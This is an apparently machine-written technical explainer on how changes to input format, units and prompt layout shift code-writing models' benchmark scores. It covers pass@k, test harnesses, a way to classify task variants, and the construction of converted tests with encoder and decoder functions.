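# How changes to input format shift the scores of code-writing language models

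## What a coding score measures and where the input format enters

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. To measure how well one writes code, researchers give it a fixed set of programming tasks and run the programs it writes against tests. The tasks and tests together are called a benchmark. The main score is the percentage of tasks for which the model's program gives the right output on every test.

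That percentage, which people tend to read as a measure of programming skill, also depends on the input format, meaning the fields, arrangement, types and units of the data a program receives. A temperature can arrive as a bare number, as the third item in a list or inside a nested record, in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, and a program written for one of these will usually fail on the others. So a model's score can change with the format even when the underlying problem is the same.

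### From prompt to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. One of the easiest is to write a function named `incr_list`. The prompt (the text the model receives) contains the function's first line, an instruction to return the list with each element increased by 1, and two worked examples. Codex, an early code-writing model, had to continue this text. The single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` is a correct continuation.

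The rest is the job of the harness, the software that sends the prompt, extracts the code from the reply, runs it and grades it. In 2021, extraction mostly meant cutting off the output in the right place. Codex would continue into further functions, so the harness stopped it at the first sign of a new one. Current models usually give chat-style replies with explanation around the code, so the harness has to find the program inside the reply. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers twelve programming languages, puts an empty code block in the prompt and instructs the model to output only the complete program.

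The harness then runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents faulty or malicious programs from doing damage. Ivanova and colleagues allow each test six seconds and 4 GB of memory, with no network access. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the original harness for HumanEval, records each program as passed, timed out or failed. According to its documentation, some correct programs may fail if the machine runs short of memory.

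The last step is to compare the program's output with the expected output for each test. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per task, and LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), averages more than 18. Chen and colleagues had good reason to run programs instead of comparing their text with a known solution, because wrong programs often resembled the known solution more closely than right ones did.

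A program fails the whole task if it fails a single test. If it has a correct algorithm but reads the wrong line of its input, it scores zero, the same as an empty file. The input format can therefore affect a score that seems to measure algorithms.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@1, the probability that one generated program passes all of a task's tests, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. It is a probability because models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Codex solved `incr_list` with probability 0.9, a task about summing the odd numbers in a list's even positions with probability 0.17, and one about unscrambling a string with probability 0.005. A benchmark of just these three tasks would give a pass@1 of (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3, or about 36%. The largest Codex model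 scored 28.8% on all 164 tasks.

Evaluators estimate these probabilities by drawing several programs per task. Jain and colleagues draw ten and take the fraction that pass.

Chen and colleagues also reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Earlier work had drawn exactly k programs and checked whether any succeeded, which gives a noisy estimate. They instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each task

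pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. With ten programs, three of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3.

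Pass@k is poorly suited to measuring the effects of format when k is large. If a change of format cuts a model's chance of solving a task in one attempt from 0.9 to 0.3, pass@1 falls by 60 percentage points, while pass@10 falls only from almost 1 to 0.97.

### Function arguments and standard input

Programs in these benchmarks receive their data in one of two ways. Take a small task: count how many water-level readings exceed a limit. In the functional format the model writes a function, and the harness calls it with ready-made values:

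```
def count_above(limit, readings):
    return sum(r > limit for r in readings)
assert count_above(10, [4, 12, 30]) == 2
```

The third line is the test. In the other format the program reads text from standard input, the stream through which an operating system feeds characters to a program, and prints its answer:

```
limit = int(input())
readings = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(sum(r > limit for r in readings))
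```

Its test input is text with 10 on the first line and 4 12 30 on the second, and the expected output is the text 2.

Function-call and standard-input problems differ in whether the harness or the model's code turns text into values. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which describes a large training set of contest problems, includes grading code for both cases. For functions, the harness converts the stored text into numbers and lists before the call. For standard input, it starts the program and passes it the raw string, and the model's code must do all the parsing.

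The conventions for that parsing vary. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) converts function tests to text by putting each variable on its own line and separating list items with spaces, as above. Ivanova and colleagues write lists the same way, but for a table they first add a line with the number of rows. Contest problems often give the size of a plain list too. If a line with the number of readings, 3, came before the readings, the program above would treat the 3 as its only reading and print 0 without raising an error.

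Both formats are common, and benchmarks often mix them. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that break problems into parts and coordinate their own work. It tested them on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, of which 73 use standard input and 27 use function calls.

The effect of input format is hard to measure by comparing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, where most problems read standard input. Codex had been trained mainly on other kinds of code. They added one input/output example to each prompt as a formatting hint. Even on the introductory problems, Codex solved only 4.1% at the first attempt, compared with 28.8% on HumanEval. But the two benchmarks contain different problems, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to format. Measuring that requires a variant, which is a copy of a benchmark task in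 which the evaluator has changed one stated thing.

### Four places where "format" can change

People use the word format for several things, and they cost passes at different points in the pipeline.

Prompt layout is the prompt's headings, spacing, and section order. Changing it doesn't change the requested program or the tests. A new layout can lower the score only by changing the model's reply, when the model writes a worse program or wraps a good one in a format the harness doesn't handle.

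Changing the fields or arrangement of the data calls for different code. Suppose each water-level reading is now a record with a station name and a level. The expression `r > limit` then compares a record with a number, so Python raises an error and the old code fails when it runs. If the old code still runs on the new data, as with the extra line above, the failure appears only when the harness compares outputs.

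Names are part of this interface too. The prompts in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, omit the function name that the tests call. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) supplied the names to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The second figure comes from a new set of answers, but so large a rise suggests that most of the earlier failures occurred because the function name didn't match the one in the tests.

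Unit mismatches are harder to notice because they don't necessarily cause a crash. If the limit in the example is given as 0.1 metres while the readings stay in centimetres, the function runs normally but returns 3 instead of 2. The error appears only when the test compares that result with the expected output, and there it looks exactly like a faulty algorithm.

The format of a model's reply can affect its score when the harness extracts the code. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that return their code inside JSON, a text notation for structured data. The code's line breaks can then arrive as literal backslash characters, and pass rates fall to near zero unless the harness restores the line breaks.

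### What a shifted score can mean

Many of these losses amount to a few tasks in a hundred, and people make decisions on differences of that size. In tests by Gao and colleagues, with a single call per problem, Claude Fable 5 solved 90.4% of the problems and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 88.4%. One run through the 100 problems cost $61.11 with the first model and $3.46 with the second. A buyer weighing two points of accuracy against nearly eighteen times the price ought to know whether another input format would have closed the gap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, names procurement among the decisions that evaluation practices should inform. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, benchmark results also feed into the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness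 Framework, its rules for severe risks from its models. In safety decisions, a score that is too low can do as much harm as one that is too high, because a model that struggles with a test's format may still have the dangerous ability being tested.

If a model's pass@1 falls from 80% to 74% after an evaluator converts every length in a benchmark from centimetres to metres, the drop has four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

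The score may have dropped because the model lacks the ability to program the computation the new tasks require, in any format. Converting units seldom makes a problem harder, but a careless conversion can. If it turns whole numbers of centimetres into decimals, a task that involves checking whether two lengths are equal now also tests whether the model knows about rounding error.

A lower score when readings are given in metres instead of centimetres may reflect format sensitivity, which is a change in the model's success caused by how a task is presented or its data encoded, while the underlying computation stays the same. The model can count readings above a limit and did so reliably in centimetres. Given metres, it fails to convert one of the values or converts it twice.

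A grading artefact is a change in score caused by the harness or the tests, not by a change in whether the code does what was asked. For example, a correct program can fail because the evaluator forgot to convert one expected output. Such faults can affect some models more than others. Gao and colleagues corrected two defects in the grading of LiveCodeBench and re-scored the programs they already had. GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 69.8% to 80.8% and Claude Fable 5 from 87.4% to 90.4%, which cut the gap between them from 17.6 points to 9.6. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, advises evaluators always to grade the outputs they compare by the same criteria, while how strictly they standardise the prompts depends on what they want to learn. Keeping the criteria the same is harder when the units change, because the expected outputs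 may have to change as well.

The remaining explanation is chance. The model generated different programs the second time, and fewer happened to pass. Chance alone can easily produce a six-point difference. The research group Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions, under several prompts and randomness settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

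## Sorting input changes by what they leave the same

Before running a test, an evaluator has to decide what a change to the input leaves the same, because this affects what the result means. If a model's score drops six points when lengths are given in metres, the model may be sensitive to the format. If the change alters what the programs are required to do, the same drop may mean that the new tasks are harder. If the model keeps writing the same programs after the requirements change, it is ignoring part of the task.

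A change is meaning-preserving if every program that was correct before is still correct. An interface change requires different code to read or convert the data, but the computation stays the same. A requirement change alters the rule that determines the right answer.

Under a meaning-preserving change, a good model's pass@1 should stay the same, apart from random variation. The model may write a different program, but the old one would work just as well. Under an interface change, the old program should fail, and a good model writes new code to read the data but keeps the same computation. Its score should still stay about the same, unless the new input-reading code is hard to write. Under a requirement change, a good model writes a program that gives different answers on at least some inputs. Its score may change, depending on whether the new rule is as easy to program as the old one.

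### Average speed in four variants

Take a function that receives a list of trips and returns the average speed in km/h, meaning total distance divided by total time:

```
def average_speed(trips):
    km = sum(t["distance_km"] for t in trips)
    hours = sum(t["hours"] for t in trips)
    return km / hours
```

Trips of 100 km in 2 hours and 50 km in 1 hour give an average speed of 150 / 3 = 50 km/h. That input and four variants of it appear below.

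```
# Original
[{"distance_km": 100, "hours": 2},
 {"distance_km": 50, "hours": 1}]

# Each trip gains a vehicle_id, which the task never uses
[{"vehicle_id": 7, "distance_km": 100, "hours": 2},
 {"vehicle_id": 9, "distance_km": 50, "hours": 1}]

# Each trip gains a "valid" field; skip the trips where it is false
[{"distance_km": 100, "hours": 2, "valid": True},
 {"distance_km": 50, "hours": 1, "valid": True},
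 {"distance_km": 90, "hours": 1, "valid": False}]

# Trips are nested by vehicle
[{"vehicle_id": 7, "trips": [{"distance_km": 100, "hours": 2}]},
 {"vehicle_id": 9, "trips": [{"distance_km": 50, "hours": 1}]}]

# Distances arrive in miles; the answer stays in km/h
[{"distance_miles": 62.14, "hours": 2},
 {"distance_miles": 31.07, "hours": 1}]
```

The right answer is 50 every time, apart from a little rounding in the last variant. The original program does not always find it:

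| Variant | What the original program does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Unused `vehicle_id` | Returns 50 | Meaning-preserving, if programs read fields by name |
| `valid` field | Returns 60, which is wrong | Requirement change |
| Nested by vehicle | Stops with an error | Interface change |
| Miles in, km/h out | Stops with an error | Interface change |

The first two variants each add one field to every trip, but they belong to different classes because of the sentence about skipping trips in the task description. An evaluator therefore can't determine the class from the input alone.

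The `valid` variant has a third trip because both original trips went at 50 km/h. With only those two, marking one false would leave the average at 50, and a program that ignored the new field would pass. Building tests that catch such programs takes work of its own.

The nested variant changes only the interface if the task is still to compute one average over all trips. If the task is now to compute an average per vehicle, the rule has changed as well, and either change could cause a drop in the score.

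If the input distance is changed to miles, the class of the change also depends on the output's unit. Suppose the field had the neutral name `distance` and the task required miles per hour. The original formula would be right without any conversion, so the change would be meaning-preserving. If the task still required km/h, the same program would run without an error but return the wrong answer, about 31.

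### Why an unused field is not always harmless

The original program reads `distance_km` and `hours` by name, so adding a vehicle number doesn't affect it. Many programs read by position instead, especially when data arrive as plain lists or lines of text. If each trip is a list such as `[100, 2]`, a program can take the first item as the distance and the second as the time. If the vehicle number is then added at the front of each list, the program divides the sum of the vehicle numbers by the sum of the distances and returns 16 / 150, or about 0.11.

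Putting the new field at the end helps only some of these programs. A program that picks out the first two items by position still works, but one that unpacks each trip with `for km, hours in trips` stops with an error because each trip now has three items for two variables. Named records can cause the same error, since Python keeps a record's fields in order and a program can unpack its values the same way.

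A change preserves meaning only if every program that was correct before stays correct, so adding the unused field is an interface change if even one correct program reads fields by position. Reading by position was correct if the original task specified exactly two fields in a fixed order. If the task included a warning that records might contain other fields, a program that read by position was already wrong, even though it passed the tests. The simplest fix is to put this warning in both versions of the task and score the model again on the original, since its prompt has changed too.

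An addition that doesn't change what a program does may still affect the model. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) asked eight models to write tests for existing programs. One edit added an unused parameter to a function and updated every call to match, so the program behaved exactly as before. After this edit, the models wrote 8.1 tests per program on average, down from 13.2, and the share of the program's lines that the tests ran fell from 79.3% to 65.7%. These numbers don't carry over directly to writing solutions, but they are a reason to measure the effect of an unused field instead of assuming it is zero.

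### Where earlier classifications put interface changes

Most published schemes have no separate class for interface changes. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), for example, sorts code edits into syntactic ones, such as renaming a variable, structural ones, such as reordering functions, and semantic ones, such as changing a constant. Syntactic and structural edits don't change the program's behaviour, while semantic edits change it slightly. Switching the input to miles is an interface change and fits none of these classes well.

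*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much models' answers depend on the wording of prompts, treats a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. This test works for questions with a fixed answer. In a coding task, however, the answer is a program, and the test is misleading if an evaluator applies it to the program's output. The miles variant would then pass, because the correct output is still 50 km/h and the prompt still has all the necessary information, even though the original program no longer works.

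Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) used an older scheme in *DS-1000*, a benchmark of 1,000 data-science problems. They started from 451 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and rewrote many of them so that models couldn't just recall a published answer. They made 152 surface rewrites, which keep the same reference solution but might reword the problem or give a longer example. Another 235 were semantic rewrites, which change the solution but are meant to be no harder, such as asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. The remaining 162 rewrites were deliberately difficult.

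Surface rewrites correspond roughly to meaning-preserving changes. The semantic group is more mixed. Replacing maximum with minimum changes the requirement, but asking for a single column (a Series) instead of a table (a DataFrame) changes the type of the result, which is closer to an interface change on the output side. A lower score across the whole group could therefore mean either that the model missed a new rule or that it returned the right values in the wrong type.

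The best model at the time, a later version of Codex, solved 53.2% of one set of original problems and 49.8% of their surface rewrites. Its score fell from 47.2% to 38.2% after semantic rewrites of a second set, and from 46.8% to 21.0% after difficult rewrites of a third. Lai and colleagues saw much larger effects in a pilot on 20 exercises from *numpy-100*, a collection whose solutions people had copied several thousand times on GitHub. The model scored 72.5% on the original exercises, 50.8% after surface rewrites and 23.6% after semantic ones. In 36% of cases, it answered the semantic rewrite with the solution to the original exercise. The sample is small, but this last figure shows what the model did when it failed, which the scores do not.

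Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced EvoEval, which has a similar two-way split. They had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems and then checked the results by hand. Two sets only reword the problem, making it longer or shorter. Five sets change the problem itself. One of these, called Subtle, makes a small change that keeps the difficulty roughly the same. For example, a HumanEval problem about counting the vowels in a string becomes one about counting only the lowercase vowels.

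Across 51 models, scores on Subtle were on average 5.0% lower than on all of HumanEval. But Subtle is based on only 100 of HumanEval's problems, which were easier than the rest. Compared with scores on those same 100 problems, the drop was 24.0%. An evaluator who compares such a variant with the full benchmark can miss most of the effect.

Xia and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions lost 3.4% on the longer rewordings and 4.0% on the shorter ones, while base models, which only continue text, gained slightly on both. Xia and colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models had overfitted to the exact text of HumanEval.

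### Small edits that change the answer

These benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much. Later work tested more directly whether a model notices a small change that matters. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Success is in the Details*, call this sensitivity, as distinct from robustness, which is stability under changes that don't matter. Their benchmark, CTF-Code (for "counterfactual"), contains 186 problems built to change the wording as little as possible and the solution as much as possible.

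Luo and colleagues started from the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, nearly all of which strong models could already solve. Three OpenAI models each proposed five rewrites of every problem, and the researchers discarded any that differed from the original text by more than 13%, measured in single-character edits. Competition programmers then sorted the rest into broken problems, problems that only looked different, and problems with a different answer, and wrote solutions for the last group. The test inputs stayed the same, and running the new solutions on them produced the new expected outputs.

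One of their examples shows how hard the sorting can be. Three cards lie in a row with the letters a, b and c in some order, and the program must decide whether swapping at most one pair can produce abc. One rewrite allows reversing any stretch of cards instead. With three cards, this permits exactly the same moves, so the old program is still correct and the change is meaning-preserving, even though the rule reads differently. Another rewrite adds the word "adjacent", so that only adjacent cards can be swapped, and cba is no longer solvable. The other five arrangements keep their answers, so a program that ignored the new word would pass any test set that left out cba.

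Even this careful procedure has no category for interface changes. In another problem, each person's record is a string that includes a two-digit age, and the program counts the people over 60. One rewrite puts the age in hexadecimal (base 16), so the digits 45 now stand for 69. The annotators grouped this rewrite with the problems that have a different answer, although the rule is still to count people over 60 and only the encoding of the age has changed.

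Most of the models that Luo and colleagues tested did worse on the edited problems, often by more than 15%. The drop was smaller for models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and for larger models within the Qwen2.5-Coder family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the edited problems than on the originals. The most common error was solving the original problem instead of the edited one. Some models accounted for the edit but still failed through an ordinary lack of ability, for instance by mishandling boundary cases.

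Luo and colleagues also trained models on similar pairs of problems. One 14-billion-parameter model, trained on ordinary data, scored 76.3% on the originals and 59.9% on the edited versions. With the paired data added, it scored 79.5% and 60.8%, so the gap widened from 16.4 to 18.7 points. Only by comparing the paired scores can we see that the training made the model better at programming without making it noticeably better at spotting the edits.

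In all such comparisons, the edited task may be harder than the original. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, reduce this problem by changing only values in a fixed text, such as a number or a single character. One of their 60 templates asks for the sum of all even integers in a list from one index to another, and each version uses different indices. Each version requires a different program, but there is little reason to expect one to be harder than another. Even so, each of the 22 models they tested had templates where it solved some versions and failed others.

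Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, control for the effect of machine-written prompts. For each task in two Python benchmarks, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, GPT-5 altered one piece of logic in the reference solution and rewrote the prompt to match. It also reworded each original prompt without changing the task. If machine-written prompts lowered scores by themselves, the rewordings would have lowered them too. Four programmers judged 91% of the changed MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the changed BigCodeBench tasks to be about as hard as the originals, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier.

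The table shows the percentage of the original score lost after each kind of change. For example, a drop from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% loss.

| Study and tasks | Reworded, same solution | Changed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, *numpy-100* | 30% | 67% |
| Lai and colleagues, DS-1000 | 6% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MBPP+ | 0% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, BigCodeBench | 5% | 46% |

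In every row, changing the solution lowered scores more than rewording the task did. The loss varies too much for a single figure to represent the effect of a requirement change. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, lost 3% on MBPP+ and 40% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks are harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that their control rules out wording as the main cause but leaves others open, including a general difficulty in adapting to modified tasks. Separating a memorised solution from other causes takes further tests.

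### When an unchanged score is a fault

All the drops above come from grading programs against the new rule. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) instead edited 50 problems from the practice site LeetCode and ran the models' programs on the original tests. If an edit changed the task, a pass was a bad sign, because it meant that the model had solved the original problem rather than the edited one.

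The experiment used three kinds of edit, each applied in up to ten successive steps. One deleted words, another replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones, and the third reversed the meaning of a key word, for example by changing "max" to "min". Six models produced 11,853 programs. With words deleted, 85% of the programs still passed the original tests as long as the function kept its descriptive name. With key words reversed, only 54% of the programs failed the original tests, and the other 46% still solved the old problem.

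The study is good evidence that models often ignore a reversed word, but its 54% figure is a poor estimate of how often they react to one. Ismailov and Asanova didn't check whether programs that failed the old tests had solved the new task. Between 8% and 15% of the problems went unsolved even before any edit, so some of the apparent reactions are ordinary failures. The figure also averages over successive reversals. After ten reversals, fewer than 30% of programs passed the old tests for most of the non-reasoning models, which suggests that the share reacting to the first reversal was lower than 54%. On the other hand, some edited tasks may still have accepted the old program, which would bias the figure downward.

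The function's name also mattered. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral one, the typical share of programs passing the old tests after a reversal fell from 46% to 34%. A name that describes the old task contradicts the edited description, so following the name is not entirely unreasonable. Anyone changing a requirement should therefore update the names along with the description. The 54% comes only from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the three reasoning models were tested only with neutral names. Under those conditions, the reasoning models returned to the old solution about as often as the others after a reversal, and slightly more often when the edit introduced jargon. This fits poorly with the smaller drops that Luo and colleagues found for reasoning models, though the two studies used different models and graded them differently.

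Newer models do something similar when they write tests. In the study by Haroon and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some edits changed a program's behavior by altering a single line. About a fifth of the tests that the models then wrote, 23,977 out of 119,163, failed on the edited program. Of those, 23,737 passed on the original program, which the models had not seen. The prompt told the models to rely on the code provided but didn't describe its purpose, so a model may have taken the edit for a bug.

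Haroon and colleagues also report that the share of passing tests fell from 100% to 79% after edits that did not change the program's behaviour. This drop is probably overstated, because they kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests all passed. A second attempt on the unedited code would probably also have scored below 100%.

Their check on the failing tests would also be useful for solutions. An evaluator can compare each program's output with the answers under both the old rule and the new one. For the three trips in the `valid` variant, 50 means that the program skipped the false trip, 60 means that it ignored the field, and any other number indicates a different mistake. Pass@1 counts 60 and any other wrong number equally as failures. If no test contains a false trip, or the only false trips went at the average speed, a program that ignores the field passes every test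 and the score does not change.

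## Building a variant whose tests are still correct

When an evaluator changes a task's input format, the tests have to change too, and a mistake in the new tests creates a grading artefact. The safest way to make the new tests is to compute them from the old ones with a short program, because the evaluator can check that program.

### Converting the old tests

The method needs the original tests and a reference solution, which is a program known to be correct. Call the reference solution f. If the change leaves the computation alone, the steps are:

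1. State the change in one sentence, including what happens to the output. For the miles variant of the average-speed task, distances arrive in miles and the answer stays in km/h.
2. Run f on the original tests. If it fails, repair the task or drop it.
3. Write an encoder E, which turns an old input into a new one.
4. Write a decoder D, which turns a new input back into an old one.
5. Check that D(E(x)) = x for every test input x.
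6. Define the new reference solution as g(y) = f(D(y)). It decodes the new input and runs the old program on the result.
7. Encode each test input and run g on it to get the expected output.
8. Run both f and g on the new tests, using the same harness that will grade the models.

For the miles variant, the encoder, the decoder and the new reference solution take a few lines:

```
KM_PER_MILE = 1.609344

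def encode(trips):
    return [{"distance_miles": t["distance_km"] / KM_PER_MILE,
             "hours": t["hours"]} for t in trips]

def decode(trips):
    return [{"distance_km": t["distance_miles"] * KM_PER_MILE,
             "hours": t["hours"]} for t in trips]

def new_reference(trips):
    return average_speed(decode(trips))
```

If D(E(x)) = x, then g(E(x)) = f(D(E(x))) = f(x), so the new expected outputs should match the old ones. Any difference beyond rounding error points to a mistake in the encoder or decoder.

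In the final step, g should pass every test. If it doesn't, the harness is probably at fault, since g produced the tests' expected outputs. Whether f should pass depends on the class of the change. After an interface change such as this one, f should fail. With the neutral field name `distance`, though, f would still pass a test in which every distance is zero, because the result doesn't depend on whether a program converts the units.

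After a change that preserves meaning, f should pass every test, and so should other correct programs. Model-written solutions that passed the original task's tests are an easy source of such programs.

If the answer's unit or shape also changes, the new reference solution needs another function, H, to convert old answers into new ones, and becomes g(y) = H(f(D(y))). For an answer in miles per hour, H divides by 1.609344, and the expected output for the two example trips changes from 50 to about 31.07. If the answer must be in a record, H wraps the number in one. The evaluator should compare the new expected outputs with H applied to the old ones.

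The round-trip check in step 5 misses encoder and decoder mistakes that cancel each other out. For example, if the encoder multiplies by 1.609344 where it should divide, and the decoder divides where it should multiply, the check succeeds and g returns 50. But the new input gives the 100 km trip as 160.9 miles, so a correct program returns about 129.5 km/h and fails the test.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *AUXSPEC*, where they trained models to write formal specifications, which are precise, machine-checkable statements of what a program must do. They wrote two versions of each specification and proved that the versions agreed. But when an expert reviewed 300 of the problems, 9 had two versions that shared the same misunderstanding of the task. The remedy is to have someone solve the variant from its new description alone, without seeing the encoder or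 decoder.

### Why `valid` needs a new reference solution

For the unused `vehicle_id`, the encoder adds a number to each trip and the decoder deletes it. The answer doesn't depend on that number, so f(D(y)) is correct for every input.

The same approach fails for the `valid` field. Suppose an encoder sets it to true on every trip and a decoder deletes it. This pair passes the round-trip check, and f(D(y)) is right on every converted test. But on the earlier example with a false trip, f(D(y)) returns 60 instead of 50, because deleting the field turns the false trip into an ordinary one. The check can't reveal this error because nothing in the old inputs would lead an encoder to produce a false trip.

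The evaluator could instead write a function that removes the false trips and then runs f. This gives the right answers, but removing those trips is the new rule itself, so the function is a new reference solution, and the old tests provide no evidence that it is correct. The variant also needs new inputs that contain false trips. Its description has to say what should happen when every trip is false, a case the original never had, because the total time is then zero and there is no average.

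Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) dealt with this problem on a larger scale in *ALGOBENCH*. They turned contest problems into related ones that need a different algorithm, for instance by adding updates to a task about sums over a fixed list. They excluded problems whose grading is sensitive to decimal rounding. No decoder could supply the new answers, so they compared each new reference solution with a slow but clearly correct program on at least 1,000 random small inputs. They also required the old reference solution to fail, discarded descriptions too similar to the original, and checked that the new solution met its time and memory targets. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed all four checks.

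The most common reason for rejecting a candidate was that the old solution still worked, which happened 347 times. Without this check, the old solution would have solved 38.7% of the variants instead of 3.2%. Without the comparison against a slow program, 16.8% of the variants would have had a faulty reference solution.

Even these checks depend on the tests. One ALGOBENCH task is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. All the sampled programs passed, although they chose items by value per unit of weight, a shortcut that can give wrong answers.

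GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems on the first attempt and 55.8% of the variants. Song and colleagues designed the variants to require a different algorithm, so this drop does not measure format sensitivity.

Asking a model to write the extra tests is quick but risky. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one of three model-written tests for a problem has a wrong expected output, and another is so simple that incomplete programs can pass it. It is safer to let the model propose only the inputs and to compute the expected outputs with the checked reference solution. The most useful inputs are those for which the old and new reference solutions give different answers.

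### What goes wrong in the conversion

Wang and colleagues also provide the best figures on how many problems remain usable after a change of interface. They needed typed functions, whose arguments have declared types such as integer or list of integers, but their problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder used standard input. They rewrote each problem as a function and kept it only if the reference solution still passed the stored tests through the new interface. They kept 3,490 of the 4,314 Codeforces problems, or 81%.

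| Reason for rejection (Codeforces) | Problems |
|---|---|
| No reference solution reproduces the stored outputs | 361 |
| The input changes when the harness parses it and writes it out again | 259 |
| The problem has several accepted answers | 184 |
| Other harness errors | 20 |

The largest group, with 361 problems, suggests faults in the stored tests or solutions rather than in the conversion. The procedure starts by running f on the original tests to detect such faults. Excluding this group, the conversion worked for 88% of problems.

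Only 892 of the 1,440 AtCoder problems (62%) were kept. For 352 of the 548 rejected problems, the input changed when the harness parsed it and wrote it out again. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to faulty stored tests, such as ones with leading zeros or counts that didn't match the data.

Some kinds of problems drop out more often than others, and tasks with several accepted answers all do. The original score therefore has to come from only the surviving tasks, as with EvoEval's Subtle set.

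Leading zeros are lost when a program reads `007` as an integer and writes it out as `7`. This is harmless if the value is a quantity, but it destroys information if the value is a station code, so the encoder should keep station codes as text.

Grouping records can lose their original order. Suppose an encoder nests three trips by vehicle, with the first and third under vehicle 7 and the second under vehicle 9. A decoder that just joins the groups returns the trips in the order first, third, second. The average speed stays the same, but a task such as finding the first trip above 60 km/h could have a different answer. The evaluator can preserve the order by assigning consecutive trips to the same vehicle or by storing each trip's position.

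The round-trip check catches reordered lists, but in Python it misses some other changes. Python treats two records as equal if they have the same fields in a different order, and it treats the integer 2 and the decimal 2.0 as equal. A program that unpacks fields by position can fail when the fields are reordered, and one that uses a number as a list index can fail when 2 becomes 2.0. Comparing the inputs as written-out text is stricter.

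**Rounding.** The example in the previous section rounded 100 km to 62.14 miles, which is 100.005 km. The average speed is then about 50.002 km/h, so an evaluator who copies the old expected output of 50 and requires an exact match will fail correct programs. Recomputing the expected outputs from the rounded inputs fixes this, and a numerical tolerance in the grading allows for small differences in arithmetic. Neither helps if the original test checked a boundary. In a task that counts trips longer than 100 km, the original trip doesn't count and the rounded one does. The new test may be correct, but it no longer checks what happens at exactly 100 km.

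**Some problems have several correct answers.** If the task is to return any one of the fastest trips, both example trips are correct, but a stored output contains only one of them. Many programs will return whichever trip comes first, so reversing the list can make them fail an exact comparison, which looks just like format sensitivity. Wang and colleagues dropped such problems. The alternative is to use a checker that accepts every correct answer. For a variant, the evaluator can decode the input, convert the model's answer back if its format has changed, and apply the original checker.

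**Unconverted examples in the prompt.** If the description specifies miles but the worked example still contains `distance_km`, the model gets conflicting instructions. The evaluator should pass the worked examples through the same encoder as the tests, and should also convert the numerical limits in the description. A problem can have this kind of mistake even when its tests pass. Wang and colleagues audited the 892 converted AtCoder problems with working tests for missing conditions and for examples that broke the stated limits, and 215 of them, nearly a quarter, failed.

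### Checking the rewritten description

Tools that edit prompts automatically can easily make the examples inconsistent with the tests. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 edits in 11 families and gives each a fixed definition, so that different studies can apply exactly the same change. Some edits add spaces or typing errors. Others add thousands separators to numbers, reformat dates or spell out units. Others reorder the parts of a JSON Schema, which describes the fields and types that a piece of JSON data may contain.

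Most of these edits are harmless in ordinary prose. In a worked example, however, changing `1000` to `1,000` does more than change the wording, because it alters the apparent input format, and Python's `int` function rejects `1,000`. The prompt is misleading if the tests still contain `1000`, and if the evaluator changes the tests too, the edit becomes an interface change.

Tran used a language model to judge whether the edits preserved meaning. It scored the formatting, padding and normalization families at 100% and the word-level family at 74%. The test used only six input texts, one or two of them JSON, and the judge tended to treat a reordered schema as a changed message. These scores can't show that a coding task is unchanged, because the judge compared the meaning of texts and ran no programs.

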